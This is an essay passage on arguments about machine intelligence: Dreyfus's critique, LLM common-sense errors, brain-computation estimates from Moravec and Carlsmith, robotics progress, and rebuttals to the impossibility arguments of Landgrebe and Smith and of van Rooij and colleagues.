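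Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, called Brooks's robots an important advance but objected that they reacted only to a few fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks had avoided the frame problem by building robots for which little was ever relevant. His next project, a humanoid called Cog, was meant to talk and handle objects, but it did not meet its goals and was later put in a museum. Brooks had more success with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. His company iRobot sold millions of them. The early models cleaned floors without a map, though later ones make one.

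Another reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents needed bodies. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are much cheaper. Most of today's AI agents work in such environments.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was more concerned with meaning. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Harnad proposed that a system should first learn to recognize some things through its senses, perhaps with a neural network, and attach basic words to them. It could then learn other words from descriptions. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. Harnad's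 proposal resembles the robot reply to Searle, but he also explained how symbols might be linked to the world. Such a system would need senses, but not necessarily a humanlike body.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He explained this observation, which became known as **Moravec's paradox**, by evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well and without effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

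The explanation works well for hand-written programs, because programmers can write down only the steps they are aware of, but less well for machines that learn. Vision is far older than language, yet neural networks became good at recognizing objects about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. The supply of data may matter more. People have put an enormous amount of text and many pictures on the internet, but hardly any records of what their fingers feel and do when they tie a shoelace.

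### What Dreyfus said about neural networks

Machines that learn from data have largely replaced those programmed with hand-written common sense. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over." He was largely right about symbolic AI, but in 1992 he also predicted that neural networks would probably fail.

His first reason was that a network may not generalize as people do. He told a story, probably a legend, about an army network trained to spot tanks in a forest. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to detect shadows instead. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a very similar documented case, in which a network classified photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Doctors had often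 photographed malignant lesions next to one, and nothing in the training data showed that rulers were irrelevant.

Dreyfus's second reason was that relevance depends on combinations of features. A situation with *n* features, each present or absent, has 2ⁿ possible combinations, which for 100 features is more than 10³⁰. No computer could collect statistics on each of them. He thought the brain, with its vast number of connections, might manage something of the sort on a scale far beyond any foreseeable computer.

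LLMs get around this without counting combinations one by one. They use a design called a transformer, which calculates how much each word in a passage should influence the interpretation of each other word. In simplified form, the weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is a score for how well the two words match in this context, and the sum runs over all the words that word *i* can draw on. During training, the computer adjusts the numbers behind these scores whenever the model predicts the next word badly. Nobody has to list what is relevant to what, and the weights change with the situation.

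Dreyfus also argued that the intelligence comes from the people who choose a network's training examples. This is still partly true, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote and from workers who pick the better of several answers. But this training also suggests a way out of the dilemma at the end of his introduction. He thought a machine would have to share human needs and a human way of life to generalize as people do, and that nobody was likely to build one. He did not consider that a machine might pick up much of this second-hand, from billions of sentences by people who have bodies and needs.

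### Everyday reasoning in LLMs

Lenat gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police but would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". He wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle what the pronoun refers to in such sentences. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of similar pairs. By 2019 several neural networks trained on large amounts of text had scored above 90 percent on it, so Lenat was wrong about statistics, at least in the form of a large trained network.

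Language models continued to get other everyday questions wrong. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported two contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Researchers at Apple later added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. All the models did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

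In February 2026 another question spread online: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash my car? The software company Opper put it to 53 models, and 42 recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. But nearly three in ten people who answered the same question also chose walking.

These mistakes are about relevance, as Dreyfus would have expected. The models treated the size of the kiwis as important and the location of the car as unimportant. Learned systems can judge relevance, since the same systems do so correctly in most conversations and some models got the car-wash question right every time. But the mistakes show that this ability is less reliable than a person would guess from the models' performance on harder problems.

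### Robots in factories and homes

Engineers now train robots in much the same way. They often start with a model already trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of people steering a robot through a task by remote control. The model turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into a short series of motor commands. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data.

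Robots do best at repetitive work. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, a job that required them to place over 99 percent of the parts correctly in each shift. Household chores were much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 chores in a realistic simulated home, the winning system earned only 26 percent of the available credit, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

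Long chores are hard for robots partly because each step is another chance to fail. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a 20-step chore is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to 82 percent. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore make home robots much more useful, and robots that score poorly on whole chores may still have most of the skills involved.

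### Does intelligence need a body?

Dreyfus thought that people use their bodies even to understand simple sentences. One of Lenat's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" is the window. Dreyfus said that readers work this out by imagining what they would feel and do, rather than by looking up facts about dogs and glass. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, by robotics researchers at Brown University, takes a similar view. It calls LLMs very sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects Turing's idea that conversation without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence.

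Defenders of Cyc cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus rightly replied that her case doesn't settle the matter, because she still had feelings, social skills and a body that other people could move around.

LLMs are a better test because a model trained only on text has no body. Such models can interpret sentences like the one about Mary, so doing this does not require a body. AI systems have also proved famous theorems without one. A critic can point out that LLMs learned their common sense from writers who had bodies. This may explain why their common sense has gaps, but performance equivalence depends on what a machine can do, not on where it learned to do it.

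A machine needs a body to make a bed, and practice in the physical world may be the best way to fill the gaps in its common sense. If so, engineers can give learning systems cameras and hands, as they already do. Dreyfus himself thought it reasonable to believe that people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and copy them in hardware, at least well enough for intelligence in restricted fields, but he did not expect much progress in the foreseeable future.

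## How much computing power a brain has

Dreyfus had suggested that the brain copes with everyday life by having vastly more connections than any foreseeable computer. Vinge reported three positions from the Thinking Machines workshop in August 1992 on how far computers lagged behind the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were at most a thousand times slower than a human brain. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from **hardware parity**, the point at which a machine can do as many relevant operations per second as a brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too slow.

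### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec looked for a part of the brain whose job engineers could already do, and chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and robot vision programs detect the same things. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the arithmetic:

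1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections per image, which would take a program 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10⁹ instructions per second.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is less certain. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec multiplied by 10,000 and got 10¹³ operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons. But by his later figures the brain has 100 billion neurons, only a thousand times as many as the retina, so this method would give 10¹². In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave 10¹⁴. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used a similar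 method in *Brain limits* and got a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Scaling up from the retina therefore gives an estimate only to within a factor of about a hundred, even if the rest of the brain works much as the retina does.

The first list of the world's fastest computers came out ten months after the workshop. At the top, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, was a CM-5 built by Thinking Machines, the workshop's host, which did 59.7 billion operations per second on a standard test. On Moravec's 1988 figure, the gap was

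10¹³ ÷ (5.97 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 170.

By Moravec's 1998 figure, the gap was a factor of about 1,700, so the "three orders" minority could have got their answer from his own method. They and the majority may simply have had different computers in mind. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec assumed that computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate the fastest machine would make up a factor of 170 in about 15 years. But he did not expect anyone to use a rare supercomputer to imitate one person, and in *Mind Children* he forecast that a $10,000 computer would have the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030.

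A gap of ten orders of magnitude implies that the brain does about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 6 billion for each of its 100 billion neurons. Moravec credited a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, with one billion operations per second, so each neuron would match six Cray 2s. His own estimate of 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain allows each neuron only 100.

Moravec knew that this was too little to simulate a neuron. He admitted that even the 1998 figure, which allows 1,000 per neuron, was too low for that, and explained that he had in mind efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without copying each one. If such programs exist, the smaller figure is enough to match a brain's performance, though emulating a brain would take more.

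### Computing with molecules

Vinge cited two works to support the idea that a single neuron has a lot of computing power. In "Towards an Artificial Brain" (*BioSystems*, 1989), Michael Conrad of Wayne State University and his colleagues started from the fact that proteins recognize other molecules by shape. A digital computer needs an enormous number of steps to work out whether two complicated shapes fit together, but molecules fit or don't without any calculation. Conrad proposed that incoming signals change the chemistry inside a neuron, that enzymes in the cell respond to particular patterns of change, and that the neuron fires when the right enzymes are active. A single cell could then recognize patterns that would otherwise take a whole network.

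In "Computational Connectionism within Neurons" (1991), Steen Rasmussen, Stuart Hameroff and colleagues modelled microtubules, which are part of the cell's protein scaffolding. Microtubules later became part of Orch-OR, but this model uses no quantum physics. Each protein unit switches between states according to the states of its neighbours. In simulations, a network of linked microtubules learned to associate one pattern with another. Hameroff has since estimated the capacity of such a system at about 10¹⁶ operations per second per neuron, or 10²⁷ for a brain.

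Both groups modeled what molecules might do, and neither had observed it in a living neuron. The huge totals also come from counting every change in a molecule's shape as a useful operation, but the molecules in a glass of water change shape constantly too, without doing any useful computing.

Physics gives a further reason for doubt. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* uses at least

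*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain consumes about as much energy as a 20-watt bulb, as Discover puts it, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases one bit, Hameroff's 10²⁷ would take three million watts. The ten-orders figure of 6 × 10²⁰ stays under the limit, but only if the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best efficiency physics allows. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the whole question for the funder Open Philanthropy, found arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight, partly because some conceivable computers erase very little. His review is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

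### Imitating one neuron with a network

Stronger evidence that neurons are computationally powerful came from their dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. A standard artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large a network of these units must be to imitate one biological neuron. A single hidden unit was enough to imitate the integrate-and-fire model, which has no dendrites. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each to predict, to the millisecond, the firing of a detailed simulation of a rat cortical neuron with its full tree of dendrites.

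Most of the difference came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. It passes current readily only when the voltage around it is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch strengthen one another. After removing these receptors from the simulation, the team needed only one hidden layer of 128 units.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron does about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Using one such network for each of a brain's 100 billion neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, about three times the estimate of the minority who thought the computers of the early 1990s might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

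That total is an upper limit, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues soon lowered it in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). They imitated the same simulated neuron with a network designed for the purpose, which had internal memories that fade at different speeds and added up inputs branch by branch. Their network had about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the earlier one. If each number requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the total for a brain falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Since both networks imitated the same neuron, most of the original total was due to a poor choice of network.

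The computing power needed to imitate something is also a poor guide to what it can do. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues had suggested a better test, teaching a neuron a task such as recognizing handwritten digits, and Carlsmith agreed that success would be very strong evidence. In June 2026, *What can a neuron compute* reported something close to this. The researchers adjusted the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat neuron until it could classify images and sounds. It also learned to tell whether an odd number of ten inputs were active, which a standard artificial neuron cannot do even for two. But the neuron was still a simulation, and an outside algorithm with complete access to it chose the synapse settings, which a rat may have no way of finding.

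Experiments on real cells have produced less dramatic results, but they also show that neurons do more than add. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes isolated neurons that solved a problem no single standard artificial neuron can solve, which was to respond only when inputs standing for shapes came together with inputs standing for colours. In July 2026 Attila Losonczy's team published recordings from the dendrites of living mice. When a mouse entered an unfamiliar virtual environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did, according to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*. The same month, a group including all three researchers behind the seven-layer network found that human cortical neurons are harder for a network to imitate than those of other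 mammals. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence...*, attributes this to their richly branching dendrites and unusual electrical properties. Estimates based on rat neurons may therefore be too low for people.

### Evidence that neurons are simple

In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used simultaneous recordings of thousands of neurons and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He predicted whether each neuron was active from a weighted sum of the activity of others, as a standard artificial neuron would. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, predicting a typical cell required 214 inputs, which accounted for over 90 percent of the variability in its activity. The predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variability in a mouse's visual cortex and 62 percent in the worm *C. elegans*.

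These weights are not necessarily synapses. Two neurons that receive the same signals will tend to fire together, so an observer can predict one from the other even if neither affects the other. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, gave a second reason for caution with an invented neuron that has three inputs on each of two branches. It fires with probability

0.06 + 0.40(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄*x*₅*x*₆),

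where each *x* is 1 if that input is active and 0 if not. A branch therefore has an effect only when all three of its inputs are active together. A model that simply adds up the effects of the six inputs captures 55 percent of the information they carry about firing. If the observer can see only the state of each branch, an additive model captures 81 percent of what is left to explain, and at the level of the cell body 99 percent. The neuron looks simpler as the measurements get coarser, although nothing inside it has changed.

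So Lynn's result does not show that dendrites do no computing. It could still matter to engineers, who might need only the coarse behaviour. But they would need to know that the missing few percent is unimportant, and nobody knows how to check that for most of the brain. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus warned Carlsmith that a model of vision can score well on average and still fail to detect a tiger in the bushes.

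Including dendrites may also add little computation. Carlsmith compared a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs with one that first processes them in ten groups of 100, representing dendritic branches. If each addition takes one operation and each nonlinear step takes ten, the first neuron needs 1,010 operations and the second 1,120. The branched neuron can recognize much more with 11 percent more computation. The increase stays this small only if the branches are updated no more often than the inputs. A program that recalculated every branch each millisecond could need hundreds of times as much computing as one that computes only when a signal arrives.

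### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts how many signals pass between neurons. He multiplied three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal.

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He judged that learning would probably not push the total beyond that range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

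| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | In CM-5s of 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ | 170 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 1,700 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 170 to 1.7 million |
| From Spieler and colleagues, 2023 | One small network per neuron | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 30 million |
| Workshop minority, 1992 | Powerful neurons | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10 billion |
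| From Beniaguev and colleagues, 2020 | One large network per neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 30 billion |

The estimates still differ by a factor of 200 million. The higher ones are mostly for copying neurons closely, and one of them has already fallen a thousandfold because a better network was discovered. A figure near Carlsmith's range is a more reasonable guess for the computing power needed to match the brain's performance.

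### Did hardware level off?

Vinge wrote that there might never be a Singularity if neurons were as powerful as the second minority thought. He expected the first sign to be hardware improvements starting to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress.

Supercomputer progress has slowed since 1993, but later and much less than Vinge feared. Japan's Earth Simulator led the list of the fastest supercomputers in June 2002 with 35.9 trillion operations per second, 600 times the CM-5's speed in 1993. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed a thousand trillion in 2008, and El Capitan, in California, reached 1.7 million trillion in 2024. The top speed doubled about every 12 months up to 2002, every 15 months from then to 2008, and every 18 months after that.

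One measure of hardware performance, the clock speed of ordinary processors, did level off at about the predicted time. After rising for decades, it stuck at 3 to 4 billion ticks per second around 2004. The cause was heat, not a failure to automate design. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip, which happens to suit neural networks. In any case, levelling off would have been weak evidence about neurons, since engineers can automate the layout of a chip without knowing anything about brains.

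Moravec's forecasts did well. Several supercomputers had passed his figure of 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, and by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which is Carlsmith's best guess for a whole brain. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, enough by a rough calculation to run some 400,000 newer chips at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ each, or about 10²¹ operations per second in total. These are peak speeds for less precise arithmetic than the CM-5 did. Subject to that caveat, the largest machines have now crossed even the gap of ten orders of magnitude.

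### Was parity the right condition?

Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect machines to equal human intelligence before their hardware matched the brain's computing power. He expected researchers to need hardware well beyond that level because they would make many false starts with the software. John McCarthy had taken the opposite view in the 1970s. By Moravec's account, he wrote that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought this was a giant mistake. In a 1998 exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that McCarthy and others had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, and that most of what makes people intelligent is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

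The supercomputers of the early 2000s had as much computing power as Moravec estimated the human brain has, but nobody knew how to make them think, so that much power was not enough. Whether it is necessary depends on whether the question is about running a system or training it.

The leading companies no longer publish the size of their models, but Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024. It has 405 billion adjustable numbers and performs about two operations for each of them to produce a word or piece of a word, or about 8 × 10¹¹ operations in all. At 50 pieces per second, far faster than anyone talks, one conversation takes 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is 4 percent of Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. A brain also has to see, move a body and keep learning, and in Moravec's view seeing and moving account for most of its work. Even so,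 a machine can evidently do a good deal of intellectual work with less computing than a brain probably uses.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model. A brain that does 10¹⁵ per second would take about 1,200 years to do as many. Machine-learning models normally take far more computing to train than to run. One of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier, took a billion times as much computing to train as it needs to classify a picture. McCarthy was therefore wrong about the computers of the 1970s, at least for the methods that eventually worked. Vinge was closer to right in expecting to need more computing power than a brain has, though most of the extra computing went into training rather than into programmers' false starts.

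### The brain's advantage in energy

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so even if it matches a brain's computing power, it uses up to 35 times as much energy per second. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) objects that such comparisons ignore how much work each system does. If one chip serving many users writes a total of 1,000 words per second, it uses 0.7 joules per word, while someone who speaks 150 words per minute with a 20-watt brain uses 8 joules per word. The chip loses this advantage if the model needs many chips or writes long hidden reasoning before it answers.

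The brain's lead in energy efficiency is much larger for learning. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, less than many households use in one. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million hours of H100 time, or about 22 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone, which is as much as about 6,000 brains use in twenty years. But as Moravec pointed out in 1998, engineers can copy a trained program, while every person has to learn individually. If there are more than about 6,000 copies of the model, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses in twenty years.

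## Two recent claims of mathematical impossibility

Faster computers would not help if mathematics ruled out a machine with human intelligence. Lucas and Penrose tried to show that it does by using Gödel's theorem, and two more recent works use other arguments. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can write down the mathematics such a machine would need. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but they claim to have proved that nobody can train a machine to behave like a human in any realistic amount of time.

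### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022, argue as follows:

1. An AGI would be at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
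4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They mean that it will never happen, and they think engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence. Unlike Penrose, they do not rely on undiscovered physics. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics and deny only that anyone can use those laws to calculate what it will do.

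Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clockwork, which follow strict rules and which an engineer can study in isolation. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the weather, the economy and turbulent water as examples of complex systems. They say that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averages leave out something important. A thousand rolls of one die have about the same average as one roll each of a thousand dice, but the average of a thousand people's lives says little about how one person's will go. Complex systems are also non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. In snakes and ladders, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the die, whereas a remark in a conversation may depend on a quarrel ten years ago.

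Dependence on the past is not much of an obstacle by itself. If the next step depends on the last *k* steps, a programmer can treat all *k* of them as the present state. LLMs do something similar when they use a whole conversation to generate the next word. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about novelty is better. People keep saying and doing new things, so a model always learns from data that no longer quite match the world. But people have the same difficulty, since they can learn only from past experience.

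### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, pointed out that "nobody can model complex systems" may mean either that mathematicians don't know how to do it or that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the latter, and compare their claim to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith don't derive one from the assumption that someone has a good model of the brain. They offer reasons for pessimism instead of a proof, arguing that existing methods fail, that a successful method would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought no such advance possible.

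They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it conflicts with well-tested laws, such as the conservation of energy, but nobody has found a law that conflicts with AGI.

Part of the problem is how Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems. At one point they describe them as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict as reliably as technology requires. This makes premise 4 true by definition, but they still have to prove premise 5, that the brain is such a system. Rapaport noticed that the textbook they cite on complex systems calls these systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

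The premise that engineers must emulate a brain is weaker still. As Rapaport put it, Landgrebe and Smith argue as if the only way to the moon were a ladder, and no ladder could be long enough. A machine has to perform within the range of human ability, but it may use other methods and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith complain that a machine with an inadequate model of language will miss a pun or give a routine answer to a cry for help, but people sometimes do that too. Engineers also don't need a complete mathematical analysis of what they build. People have built many steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith count as complex systems.

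In their book, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. A year later, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the chapter title "Why machines will not master human language", and their publisher says that the core argument "remains the same". They can still argue that fluent conversation falls short of mastery, but LLMs now converse at length on almost any subject, so the shortage of data was not the barrier they described.

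### Learning to be human from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that some program behaves as people do, and ask how long it would take in practice to find one. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

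The data are pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of the situation. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as she likes from a probability distribution *D*. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. The problem, called **AI-by-Learning**, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

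Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show any of 5 of them, the fraction is 5 percent, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

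According to the "Ingenia theorem", no method can do this in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The proof relies on a problem called **Perfect-vs-Chance**. The input is a set of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

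Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this seemingly easy task is intractable, based on results Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Hirahara's proof uses randomness, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that computers cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time, even if they can make random choices and occasional mistakes. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, but nobody has proved it. It implies that P ≠ NP.

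The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and give them to *M*.
3. Run *M* several times, because it may fail, and keep the best program it produces.
4. Test this program on new strings. If it does clearly better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
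5. This procedure would solve an intractable problem in polynomial time, so *M* cannot exist.

The test in step 4 is quick. With 10,000 new strings, guessing by coin toss gets about 5,000 labels right, give or take 50, so a score of 6,000 is decisive. Detecting a smaller advantage ε takes more strings, roughly 1/ε², but still only polynomially many in *n*.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that systems seem human-like only because people's tests are too easy. They cite stricter tests that exposed large differences between AI systems and people. But these differences are weak evidence for the theorem, because Ingenia's program only has to beat chance. A system that behaves like a human in half of all situations makes a huge number of mistakes and still beats chance easily. Writing is a kind of human behaviour,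 and LLMs predict the next word of it correctly far more often than random guessing would.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a method may work for short situations and become impractical for longer ones. That is true, since the theorem concerns how running time grows with length. For the same reason, it does not establish at what length a method becomes impractical, or whether people ever meet situations that long. Running times that grow faster than every fixed power of *n* can also differ enormously. When *n* is 400, a method that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps needs about a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹²⁰. The theorem is consistent with either, so it does not by itself support the further claim that scaling up to human-level situations will "necessarily" take an astronomical amount of time and data.

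### Guerzhoy's objection

A computer scientist at the University of Toronto found a more basic error. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepted that no fast method can learn from every possible distribution. But the data in AI-by-Learning are supposed to come from human behaviour, while the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. *M* might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings it receives in Step 2, because it was never supposed to handle them. That failure would not contradict the assumption that *M* can learn human behaviour.

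The appendix to the original paper avoids this by requiring *M* to work "regardless of the distribution". That makes the proof valid but changes the theorem. Ingenia now has to learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, although her goal was only to learn how people behave.

Guerzhoy showed that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn.

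Van Rooij and colleagues mistake the hardest case for the case at hand. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), a computer looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but formulas made only of two-part clauses are easy to solve. Proving that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard things to learn.

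### A brightness rule and a secret key

Two ways of labelling the same pictures show how much the difficulty of learning depends on the pattern. Suppose each picture is labelled 1 if its average brightness is at least 128, and 0 otherwise. A learner that looks at average brightness only has to find the cutoff, which lies between the brightest picture labelled 0 and the dimmest labelled 1. Each new example tends to narrow that gap. After *m* examples, the learner's error rate is around 1/*m*, so a thousand pictures are plenty.

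Now suppose that each label is one bit of the output of a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles the picture together with a secret key. With the key, a short, fast program can label every picture correctly. But changing a single pixel flips the label about half the time, and even after a million examples, someone without the key can predict the next label no better than by tossing a coin. Cryptographers call a function with this property pseudorandom. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that by definition no one can learn such a function in polynomial time, a point Leslie Valiant made in 1984. Computer scientists therefore already had good reason to think that some simple programs are unlearnable.

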